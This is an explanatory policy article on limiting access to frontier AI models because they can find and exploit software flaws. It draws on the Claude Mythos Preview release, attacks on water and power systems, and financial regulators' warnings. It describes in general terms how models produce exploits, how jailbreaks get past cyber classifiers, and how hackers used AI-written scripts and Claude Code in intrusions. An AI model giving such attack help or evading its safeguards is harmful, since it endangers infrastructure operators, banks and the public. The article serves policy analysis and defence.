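# Restricting Access to Frontier AI Models Because of Their Cyberattack Capability, with Critical Infrastructure and Finance as the Main Cases

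## What does it mean to restrict an AI model because of its cyber capability?

Restricting an AI model because of its cyber capability means limiting who may use it, or what they may use it for, because it can find weaknesses in software and turn them into attacks. The developer usually decides to do this, though a government can also order it. These restrictions apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

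The question became urgent on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to eleven partner organisations and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, rather than putting it on general sale.

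*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, without Anthropic setting out to build a hacking tool. The same improvements made the model better at repairing software. A developer therefore cannot easily leave out the hacking skill and keep the rest, so the argument is mostly about access to the model.

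### From flaw to patch

Suppose thousands of organisations, including a bank and a water company, exchange files through the same server program. Eleven years ago, a programmer wrote a line that copies the name of each incoming file into a space of 256 characters, and forgot to check that the name fits. A longer name overwrites whatever the program keeps in the neighbouring memory. That line is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. It is also a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it. No patch exists, so the bank is exposed even if it runs its own systems impeccably.

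Finding a flaw in software means reading code, guessing where an assumption might fail, and running the program to check. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview do this in an isolated environment. The model received a program with its source code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability, tested its guesses, and returned either nothing or a bug report with steps to reproduce the fault. One flaw it found, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. A program's maintainers need such reports to fix flaws, but an attacker could use the same reports to exploit them. Skills that can serve both defense and attack are called dual-use.

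The flaw in the file server is only a weakness so far, because a name of 5,000 characters will probably just crash the program. To take control, an attacker has to compose the name so that the surplus characters land in the right place and make the server run the attacker's instructions, despite the operating system's defences. Code or a procedure that does this is called an exploit. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. This is presumably in part because exploits take expert labour to develop.

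In tests, models have also produced crashes more often than working exploits. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave several models 18 flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, with the models' safeguards off. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sells to the public, produced a crash for 11 of the flaws and a working exploit for 2. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 and a working exploit for 8. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits, which worried Anthropic more than its ability to find flaws, as one of the main reasons for its limited release.

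Defenders also write exploits, because a working exploit shows a maintainer with 300 bug reports which bug to fix first. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that looked harmless from reading the code, because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. Only an attempt to exploit the flaw revealed that the protection did not apply there.

An attacker who has an exploit must still find organisations that run the file server, deliver the malicious file name and avoid detection. A successful attempt is called an intrusion, and it gives the attacker a foothold in someone else's network from which to look for something to steal, lock or break. At the water company, that might be the operational technology, the computers and controllers that run pumps and valves. Security firms take the same steps in a penetration test, in which a company hires them to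 break into its own systems and report how they did it. The commands can be identical, but the testers have the owner's permission, which a model cannot verify from the request alone. Crude blocking is therefore a poor answer. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal by topic is insufficient and proposes weighing each request along several dimensions of its value to offence and defence.

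Eventually the maintainers learn of the flaw and publish a patch, a software change that removes it. The patch protects only the machines on which someone installs it. Because the flaw is now public, security researchers call it an N-day, and they call the time before the patch is installed the patch gap. The patch also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software to see which line changed. That used to be slow. The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, whereas Mythos Preview, in tests by Xiao and colleagues, wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Defenders also compare the two versions, to check that a patch removes the flaw or to write a rule that detects attacks on unpatched machines.

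Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a skill they share is an empirical question, and the answer may change over time. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now standard defensive tools. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of AI models in the long run, after a dangerous transition. This forecast comes from a company that sells such models, and one precedent is weak support for it.

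### Forms of restriction

The strictest way to restrict a model is not to release it. The model stays on the developer's machines, and only the developer controls its use unless someone steals it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, goes further and sets a capability limit beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system, however tightly access is restricted.

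Release to named partners is somewhat looser. The developer chooses each partner and can cut any of them off, while each partner is responsible for its own staff. Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way, and in June 2026 it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the group, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 the same way. It did so at the US government's request and told the government who was taking part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

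Under tiered access, users who can prove that they meet the developer's conditions get more cyber capability than the public, and higher tiers get more than lower ones. OpenAI introduced such a scheme in February 2026 and later added a more permissive model for the highest tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Some uses, such as extortion and physical damage, are forbidden in every tier, and the company can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Control depends on an identity check at the start and monitoring afterwards. Tiered access also gives developers a good deal of power over another industry because, as Axios observed in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), they now decide which security firms and infrastructure operators get the best tools.

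A developer can also release a model to everyone and block risky cyber requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version helps with defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocks the creation of exploits, as Android Central reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The developer knows little about most of these users, so it relies on safeguards: the model's trained refusals, account monitoring, and cyber classifiers, which are automated filters that detect and block risky requests or answers. Anyone who knows a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, can get around them.

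A developer that releases a model generally, without blocks, has less control over how people use it. The developer still runs the model on its own computers and can close the account of a user it catches misusing the model, but by then the user has already received the help.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files that make up the model, and anyone can download them, run them and remove the model's refusals by further training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* rejects open-weight release for the most capable systems, because hosted access allows identity checks, logging and revocation, and a downloaded copy allows none of them. A developer can tighten the other forms of access later for future use, but it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded.

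### Capability, reachable capability and harm

Capability, reachable capability and harm each need separate evidence, but much of the public argument conflates them. Capability is what the underlying model can do, which testers often measure with its safeguards off. Reachable capability is what a particular user can get from the model through its safeguards. Harm is the damage an attacker causes in the world.

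GPT-6 Astra shows how much a model's capability can differ from its reachable capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that "with the right tools and access" it can discover zero-days and develop new attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing it at every stage. OpenAI announces the model's broad release in the same document. The rating and the release are consistent if the blocks hold, because members of the public do not get the access on which the rating is based. A model can also have several reachable capabilities at once. When OpenAI compared its models on cyber tests, it listed GPT-5.6 Sol separately with general access and with the access it grants defenders under its Daybreak programme, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.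 The Next Web concluded that OpenAI's capability ratings do not determine who gets access.

Cyber capability is hard to define and measure. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that it belongs to a model and its surrounding tools together, that tests can overstate harm, and that restricting the model is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

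In the file server case, a model with its safeguards off might write a working exploit overnight in a laboratory. The public version refuses when a stranger asks for the same thing, but a stranger who asks harmless-looking questions about memory handling may learn where the flaw is and finish the exploit by hand. That exploit would fail against the bank, which has installed the patch, but could work against the water company, which has not. Whether anyone is harmed then depends on when the water company installs the patch, which no test of the model measures.

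Real operations show the same gap between attempt and result. According to Just Security, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations in 2025 and got into only a handful. A high test score is therefore weak evidence that a model will cause damage, and a high refusal rate is equally weak evidence that it is safe unless someone has tried hard to get round the refusals.

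### The case for restriction

The argument for restricting a model comes down to four claims:

1. The model gives attackers uplift: they achieve more with it than with the other tools at hand.
2. The uplift could cause severe harm.
3. Restriction keeps the capability from attackers for a useful time.
4. The cost to defenders is smaller than the gain.

The case needs all of them, and any one can fail while the others stand.

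Uplift is measured against a baseline, such as what attackers can do with existing models. Early evidence suggested that Mythos Preview provided uplift. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. Xiao and colleagues estimate that, starting from a published patch, it costs about $2,000 on average to produce an exploit that turns a low-privilege Windows account into full control of the machine. Both results come from the model's developer and cover only the exploit, while an attacker also spends time finding targets, delivering the exploit and concealing the attack. The claim of uplift would fail if attackers did as well with models already on sale, or if a shortage of exploits had never held them back.

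If real uplift led only to more defaced websites, few people would want to keep a useful model from the public. The argument for restriction therefore focuses on critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, transport, telecoms and payments, whose failure would endanger lives or the economy) and on the financial system. Anthropic estimates that, for most of its Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This estimate of exposure doesn't cover how likely such an attack is or how much a model would increase that likelihood.

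Supporters of restriction concede that its benefit is temporary. Just Security holds that it "only buys time", and Anthropic expected in June 2026 that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A delay of that length helps only if defenders use it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. By June, the company had identified checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, so a longer head start in finding them would not by itself make anyone safer.

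Restricting a model harms defenders because its capabilities are dual-use. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls on AI, argues that governments face a dilemma because the capabilities that justify restriction are also the ones that allied defenders need. About 200 organisations were in Project Glasswing or joining it after the June expansion, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Just Security lists schools, hospitals and utilities among those left out, some of which run old systems that have no patches.

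Organisations without access to the restricted model can still use models already on general sale, which Carlini and colleagues found were very good at finding serious flaws, though much worse at exploiting them. They also benefit when an organisation with access repairs software that both use. If a partner fixes the file server, the water company is safer once it installs the patch, even though it never used the model. The fourth claim depends largely on how often this happens, and a developer cannot make it happen by choosing users well. Lawfare compared Anthropic's small cohort with OpenAI's wider, graduated access and found that neither had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most.

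## Why could AI-assisted attacks endanger power, water and other critical infrastructure?

Flaws in much of the equipment that runs critical infrastructure are difficult to fix. Whether AI makes a damaging attack more likely depends on what has been holding attackers back. A capable model can help attackers who lack skilled labour, but it is less help to those who can't get into a particular plant or don't know how it works.

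### How operational technology differs from office computing

The water company from the file server example has two kinds of computer. In the office, staff use laptops and servers for email, billing and payroll. At the pumping station, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the level in the water tower many times a minute, compares it with limits an engineer has set, and switches a pump on or off. Operators watch the process on a screen in a control room and can change the limits from there. The PLC, the screen and the network between them are called operational technology.

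A PLC usually stays in service as long as the machinery it controls, which can mean decades, while an office laptop lasts perhaps five years and installs its updates overnight. Siemens introduced its S7-300 controllers in the mid-1990s, and they were among the models that attackers were targeting in August 2026, according to *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and two other federal bodies.

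Patching such a controller can require stopping the process it runs. A water plant can stop for a few hours if its tower is full, but a power station may have to wait for its next planned outage, which could be a year away. The agencies also advise owners to test each update in a development environment first and to check that it works with other manufacturers' equipment on site. A small town's water department is unlikely to have such an environment. Some older systems are difficult to patch or cannot support modern security controls, as Sam Thornton of the security firm Bridewell explains in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026).

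Many controllers also accept commands from anyone who can reach them over the network. Their designers assumed that only the plant's own staff could connect. Companies later put these systems online, often so that engineers and contractors could work remotely. The US agencies describe attackers getting into Siemens controllers with default or barely configured login settings. They also say that owners who depend on outside contractors may not realise their controllers are exposed.

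Changes to safety systems are even riskier. These systems use a separate controller that monitors for dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure in a boiler, and shuts the process down before anyone gets hurt. A careless change can cause a needless shutdown or leave the plant unprotected. Siemens's safety controllers are also on the list of targets, and the agencies warn that an attacker who manipulates emergency shutdown systems could endanger staff.

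Restricting a model therefore helps a plant less than it helps an office. During a six-month delay, a company can update its laptops several times, but a plant may not have time to patch a single turbine controller. But attackers don't need a model to discover an exposed controller with a default password, and its owner can often protect it quickly, without a patch or an AI model, by disconnecting it from the internet.

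### From the office network to the pump

An attacker who wants to stop a water company's pumps but cannot reach the controllers directly would probably start in the office, where an employee gives away a password or a web server lacks a patch. ITPro reports that 88 percent of incidents at large UK organisations began through public-facing applications, remote services, phishing or misuse of valid accounts. A capable model could reduce the work involved in all four, because it can write convincing emails, sort through lists of exposed machines and turn a published flaw into an exploit.

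Once inside, the attacker maps the network and collects passwords until one belongs to an administrator. Much of this work is running commands and reading long outputs, which suits a model well. Testers ask models to attempt this on simulated networks.

The attacker then has to get from the office network to the operational network. A firewall normally separates the two, but an engineer's laptop or a contractor's remote access may connect them, and a model can help look for such a connection. Some plants instead use a unidirectional gateway, hardware that lets readings out of the plant but nothing back in. Even a more capable model cannot send a command through that gateway, so the attacker needs another route or someone on site.

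An attacker who reaches a controller needs to know about the plant it runs. A programmable logic controller (PLC) may hold thousands of numbers in its memory. One of them is 420, which might be the lowest permitted water level in centimetres, the temperature limit of a motor or a value left over from a test ten years ago. Its meaning is recorded in the engineer's drawings and the comments on the program, and the people who work there know it. A model can read stolen drawings much faster than a person can. Without them it has to experiment on live equipment, where a wrong guess may do nothing or set off an alarm.

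Sending the harmful command is comparatively easy, because free software libraries support the controllers' communication protocols. Keeping the pumps off is harder, because staff can often run them by hand.

### Three attacks that predate today's models

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three electricity distributors in Ukraine. Months earlier, they had used infected email attachments to get into the office networks, then stolen passwords for remote access and studied the control systems. On the day, they took over operators' computers and used the operators' own control screens to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers and disabled devices that connected the control rooms to the substations. The outages lasted between one and six hours.

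The operators' screens showed the attackers which breakers they could open, which was much of the plant knowledge they needed. The damage was limited because opening a breaker doesn't harm it, and staff could drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. An AI model might have shortened the months of preparation, but it would not have made the breakers harder to close.

On 7 May 2021, criminals encrypted computers on the office network of Colonial Pipeline, a company that carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They had entered with the password to an old remote-access account that required no second proof of identity. As far as investigators could tell, the attack never reached any physical equipment, but the company shut the pipeline down for fear that it would spread to the controls. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline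 on 12 May, after five days of panic buying and empty petrol stations. The criminals needed no knowledge of pipelines to cause this disruption. Because they were after money, the length of the shutdown depended mostly on how soon the company could trust its systems again.

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into the networks of US communications, energy, transport and water organisations and stayed there, in some cases for at least five years. Its members mostly used stolen accounts and the administration tools already on the machines, so that they looked like ordinary staff. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-signed a February 2024 advisory on these compromises, as its *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* notes. The group has caused no publicly known outage, but in the advisory the US agencies judged that it was positioning itself to disrupt operational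 technology in a future crisis.

Volt Typhoon seems to have been held back by its own decision to wait, though outsiders can't know how much damage it could have done. Staying hidden in many networks for years takes a lot of skilled work, and a model might help a less well-funded group do something similar. It might equally help defenders notice when an administrator's account behaves oddly.

### Does an attacker need to be an engineer?

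Volt Typhoon also copied diagrams and documents about control equipment. This supports a common objection to warnings about AI and infrastructure, which is that physical damage requires rare engineering knowledge of a particular site, and even a state has to steal it. To wreck a turbine, an attacker must know how it fails, which safety system will intervene and how to stop that system. A model trained on public manuals may be able to explain how a type of controller works, but the manuals don't show what the controller at a particular site is connected to.

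The usual reply is that an attacker can stop a service without breaking anything. Disabling billing, scheduling or remote access is enough if the operator cannot work safely or get paid without it, as in the Colonial Pipeline attack.

An attack on American water systems in July 2026 supports the reply even for operational technology. On 26 and 27 July, attackers disrupted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. They changed the network addresses and passwords of two types of Rockwell Automation controller that were reachable from the internet, according to an FBI and Environmental Protection Agency account relayed in Avertium's *Coordinated Attack on Rockwell MicroLogix PLCs Disrupts Water Systems Across 7 States* (2026). These changes require no understanding of water treatment, but they were enough to cause loss of control, loss of water pressure and flooding. The mayor of Braham,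 one of the affected towns, said that the attackers had used two internet ports and that "anyone who was on those ports got hit", as quoted in The Bond Buyer's *Municipal water systems are hit by wave of cyberattacks*. If he is right, the attackers didn't need to study each town.

The attacks had real but limited effects. Braham's plant went offline and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible, while Plymouth lost communications with two water towers and ran its system by hand, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Braham's water tower kept the supply going, according to Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*. Utilities said the attacks had not compromised public health or water quality, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026). The full tower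 and staff who could work the valves provided the safety margin a plant should have, whether a person or an AI wrote the attack.

Similar tampering can destroy property where there is no such margin. In October 2026, hackers manipulated refrigeration controls in French supermarkets until some units rose above 50°C and the shops had to throw food away, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*.

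The objection therefore applies to lasting damage to well-protected machinery, but not to interruptions of hours or days. The Minnesota case also poses a problem for supporters of restriction, because the attackers needed no zero-day and nothing they are known to have done required an advanced model. A model would add to the danger mainly if it let more people run such campaigns, or let the same people adapt them to many types of equipment at once.

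A warning also failed to prevent the attack. The FBI, CISA and NSA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) told owners to restrict direct internet access to such controllers, and the agencies had updated it on 22 July, four days before the attack began. US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible, according to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The federal government had not officially confirmed this by early August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

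### What security agencies concluded in 2026

The most prominent warning came on 22 June, a month before Minnesota. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies predicted that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations and fundamentally change both attack and defence within months. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which share intelligence. Their statement is a forecast about organisations in general and cites no incident. CyberScoop noted that it does not specifically cite secret or classified sources either. CyberScoop also interpreted the statement as predicting that the capabilities of restricted models would be broadly available to the public within the year, but the statement's wording on timing is vaguer and sets no date for public access.

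The agencies' only claim about the present is that adversaries already use AI to work faster and more effectively, and they give no example. They recommend disconnecting systems that don't need to be exposed, patching faster, replacing unsupported equipment, controlling access and rehearsing for incidents, and they concede that none of this advice is new. They cite operational systems with long update cycles as a particular reason to worry about slow patching.

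The NCSC has made two checkable forecasts about AI-assisted attacks. In June its chief executive, Richard Horne, said it was highly likely that attackers would use AI against known flaws in older infrastructure technology by 2028, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. In November the NCSC's annual report said AI-powered malware was also "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. British intelligence assessments use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90 percent.

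Even a small attack would fulfil this forecast, such as a gang using AI-written malware to lock the office computers of a single hospital. The forecast gives no probability for a regional blackout, or for a successful attack that would have failed without AI.

The NCSC forecasts more serious AI-assisted attacks than it has seen so far. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and helped with 337 of them, 80 of which were nationally significant. None of the AI use it saw in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), a summary by techUK, the British technology industry's trade body. Even state-linked intruders often used flaws that already had a patch. This fits the NCSC's prediction in its 2023 review, quoted by ITPro (2023), that AI would in the short term amplify existing threats more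 than it created new ones.

Old methods can do more harm if they become easier to use. Horne argues that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale that was once unimaginable. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence, while those with old technology and little money become more attractive targets. Many water utilities would be in the second group unless support programmes reach them.

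Horne said in a lecture that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75 percent were linked to states (reported in RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, 2026). Restricting public access to a model probably hinders state-linked attackers less than it hinders criminals, because a state can hire experts, steal a model or build its own.

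The August advisory on Siemens controllers is the clearest official report of attackers using AI against infrastructure. In it, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe attackers who search the internet for exposed controllers and use AI to write scripts that exploit known flaws. The scripts are disguised as legitimate monitoring tools and use Snap7, a free library, to read and change a controller's memory. Energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing are among the sectors the attackers target most. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, the federal agencies responsible for the energy and water sectors, co-signed the advisory.

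The agencies report no physical damage from this campaign. They judge that the attackers were probably exploring their targets, refining their tools and preparing to cause disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, by contrast, presented the campaign as hitting American infrastructure on an unprecedented scale.

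The agencies say AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time that such scripts require. If so, this weakens the objection about rare engineering knowledge, at least for the programming. But the agencies publish no measurement of the reduction and do not name the model the attackers used. The scripts relied on public information, a free library and known flaws, so a model already on sale to the public or an open-weight model may have been good enough. In that case, withholding a newer model would not have stopped this campaign, though it might still keep the same attackers from finding unknown flaws.

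## Why do financial authorities see a risk to the whole financial system?

Banks owe each other money and buy much of their software from the same companies, so an attack on one firm can disrupt many others. Financial authorities use the term systemic risk for the danger that such a disruption spreads through the financial system and harms the wider economy. They base their argument that frontier models increase this risk mainly on how firms depend on one another and what the models can do in tests, rather than on an AI-assisted attack that has already destabilized a financial system.

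### How an attack spreads

Suppose an attacker disables a large bank's payment computers one morning. The bank still has plenty of money but can't send any, so a factory with an account there can't pay its workers. Other banks run into trouble too, because many don't keep enough cash at the central bank to cover a whole day's outgoing payments. They expect to pay the afternoon's debts with the morning's receipts. If the disabled bank was due to pay a second bank £2 billion by noon, the second bank must borrow the money or delay its own payments to a third. Meanwhile, money may keep arriving at the disabled bank and sit there unused.

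A small version of this happened in November 2023, when ransomware disabled the US brokerage arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. The brokerage couldn't settle its trades in US government bonds normally and, according to press reports, briefly owed the bank BNY Mellon $9 billion. The brokerage's parent supplied the money, and the bond market kept working.

A failure at a shared supplier can also disrupt many banks at once. In July 2024, ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, which runs computer systems for small Indian banks. The national payments operator disconnected C-Edge to protect the rest of the payment system, and customers of nearly 300 banks lost access to some electronic payments for about a day. Those banks handled only about 0.5 percent of India's payments, so the wider economy was barely affected.

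The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. According to its 2026 paper *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, financial firms often run the same or very similar technology, so a flaw in one popular product could lead to a cluster of successful attacks. The ESRB worries most about the payment, clearing and settlement systems that banks use to complete transactions. A bank cannot switch overnight to another settlement system the way a shopper whose card fails can use another bank's card.

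An attack may also leave a bank with working computers but records that nobody trusts. If an intruder has been altering balances for six weeks, last night's backup contains the false figures. A backup from seven weeks ago is clean, but it lacks every wage, rent and card payment since then. The bank has to rebuild those weeks from other firms' records, some of which may have copied the same errors. Britain's National Risk Register includes a scenario in which attackers overwrite the data on hard drives in financial infrastructure. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that in this scenario recovery could take years, and that people who no longer trusted their balances might withdraw their money in large numbers.

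Deposit insurance only partly reassures financial authorities. It compensates customers when a bank fails, but it doesn't help someone whose rent is due while the bank can't read their account. Customers of healthy banks may also withdraw money if they suspect their bank uses the same software as the affected bank. In a hypothetical ESRB scenario, criminals repeatedly attack small banks until depositors move to larger ones. Rating agencies then downgrade the small banks, which raises their borrowing costs and drives out more money. The ESRB doesn't estimate how likely this scenario is.

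### Ten banks and one supplier

If ten banks each have a 2 percent chance of a serious outage in a given period, and the outages are independent, the probability that exactly five banks have one is 252 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98⁵, or about 7 in 10 million. The 252 is the number of ways to choose five banks out of ten. If all ten banks instead depend on one supplier with a 2 percent chance of failing, and nothing else ever goes wrong, the probability that all ten fail together is 2 percent. That is roughly 27,000 times the probability of exactly five independent outages.

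Each bank is no worse off, because its own chance of an outage is 2 percent in both cases. The average number of outages among the ten banks is also the same, at 0.2. A bank that looks only at its own risk therefore has no reason to avoid the popular supplier, and may even prefer it, because a large supplier can afford better security. If the supplier's chance of failing is only 0.2 percent, each bank can expect a tenth as many outages, but there is still a 1 in 500 chance that all ten banks have an outage at once.

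Real banks don't depend on one supplier for everything, and some have a fallback, but even partial dependence can make them fail together. If half of each bank's 2 percent risk comes from the shared supplier and half from its own mistakes, the probability that all ten fail together is about 1 percent.

This difference between private and shared risk also affects who looks for flaws. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, argues that firms may search too little. A bank that pays to find a flaw in shared code bears the whole cost, while every other user of the code benefits. The bulletin therefore favours coordinated scanning and information-sharing. The same reasoning bears on who should get a restricted model first, because ten banks with access might each find the same flaw and still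 have to wait for the supplier to fix it.

Supervisors can't be sure which suppliers matter most. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB cautions that these registers may omit the suppliers' own suppliers and the open-source components in their products, and that some firms are exempt from keeping one.

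### What did the authorities ask of banks in spring 2026?

Mythos Preview made this old concern urgent. S&P Global (2026) reported on 11 May that regulators in the US, the UK and the EU had talked to bank bosses about what the model could do and how banks might strengthen their defences. The report doesn't name the officials or specify what they asked for. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a Reuters article of 15 April in which one unnamed source said that the European Central Bank (ECB) would question banks about the model.

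The Association of German Banks told S&P Global that it was in continuous dialogue about Mythos with the finance ministry, the German supervisor BaFin and the central bank. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the first group with access to the model, and executives of Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY confirmed on earnings calls that their banks had since joined. Some bank executives were calmer than the interest from politicians and regulators might suggest. JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said the new models were part of a continuum that the bank had long been dealing with, and BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, called them an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology".

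From May, the authorities made their requests in public. On 15 May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement for British firms. They encouraged firms to use automated and AI-enabled defences that could respond at the speed of AI-driven attacks, and to keep better track of flaws in suppliers' products and open-source software, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*.

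The ECB asked banks to search for vulnerabilities with the AI tools they already had, and to include minor ones, which matter more if a model can combine them into a serious attack. It also wrote to banks' chief executives. In the US, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called on supervisors to communicate regularly with banks of all sizes. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) lists these and other responses. The public requests are for ordinary security work done faster, and are not evidence that the authorities knew of an imminent attack.

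In May, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, also asked Anthropic to brief the board on what Mythos Preview had found, according to The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*. The G20 set up the board after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that cross borders.

### The Financial Stability Board's letter to the G20

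In a 28 August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, Bailey argues that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across markets (FSB, 2026).

He says damage could spread mainly because banks share suppliers, which he describes as "highly concentrated third-party service providers" in Muncaster's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Firms in several countries may use the same provider, so a disruption can cross borders even if the attacker never intended it to. Countries also differ in their laws, security and ability to recover, which could make an incident worse, according to InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026). A bank in a well-prepared country may have to wait for a counterpart abroad that can't yet process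 payments.

Bailey also sees a danger in how banks defend themselves. If models find more flaws, banks will have to install more patches, and sooner. A bank that can't test them quickly enough may cause its own outage. The best-known example is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. The ESRB cites an estimate that it cost the largest US companies more than $5 billion.

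He asks financial firms and their technology providers to manage vulnerabilities better and to prepare for outages at several firms at once or at a shared provider. They should also be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines without trusting any previously installed software. A bank that can do this may recover even from an attack it did not anticipate.

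Bailey wants governments to make the safe and responsible release of advanced models a priority worldwide. Many countries have no protocols for how developers release these models or how others deploy them. The FSB's announcement doesn't define a safe release or name a body that should decide. The FSB coordinates national authorities and cannot give orders to banks or AI companies. It promised to consider what it could do within its mandate, including how financial firms might safely use frontier models for defence.

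Bailey's letter seems to consider cyberattacks the most pressing of the dangers from AI, without ranking them above a market crash. In the FSB's announcement, the words "most immediate concern" appear in a paragraph about frontier AI, after warnings about government debt, private credit and expensive AI shares. Some headlines overstated this, and The Next Web presented AI-driven attacks as the top risk to the financial system. A cyberattack and a market crash could also coincide. Investors who have borrowed heavily may have to sell quickly when prices fall, and an outage that stops them from paying or trading would make selling harder.

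The FSB's announcement contains no estimate of how likely a system-wide disruption is. The Record reported that software companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. Bailey's argument is therefore about preparing for a plausible event. It would be weaker if more months of faster flaw discovery passed without an increase in successful attacks.

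### Do banks need new rules?

Crisanto and colleagues wrote Occasional Paper 28 (September 2026) for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that helps supervisors. The views in it are their own. They call frontier models a "game changer" but conclude that the foundations of cyber security stay the same, and that banks should carry out established practices faster and more intensively.

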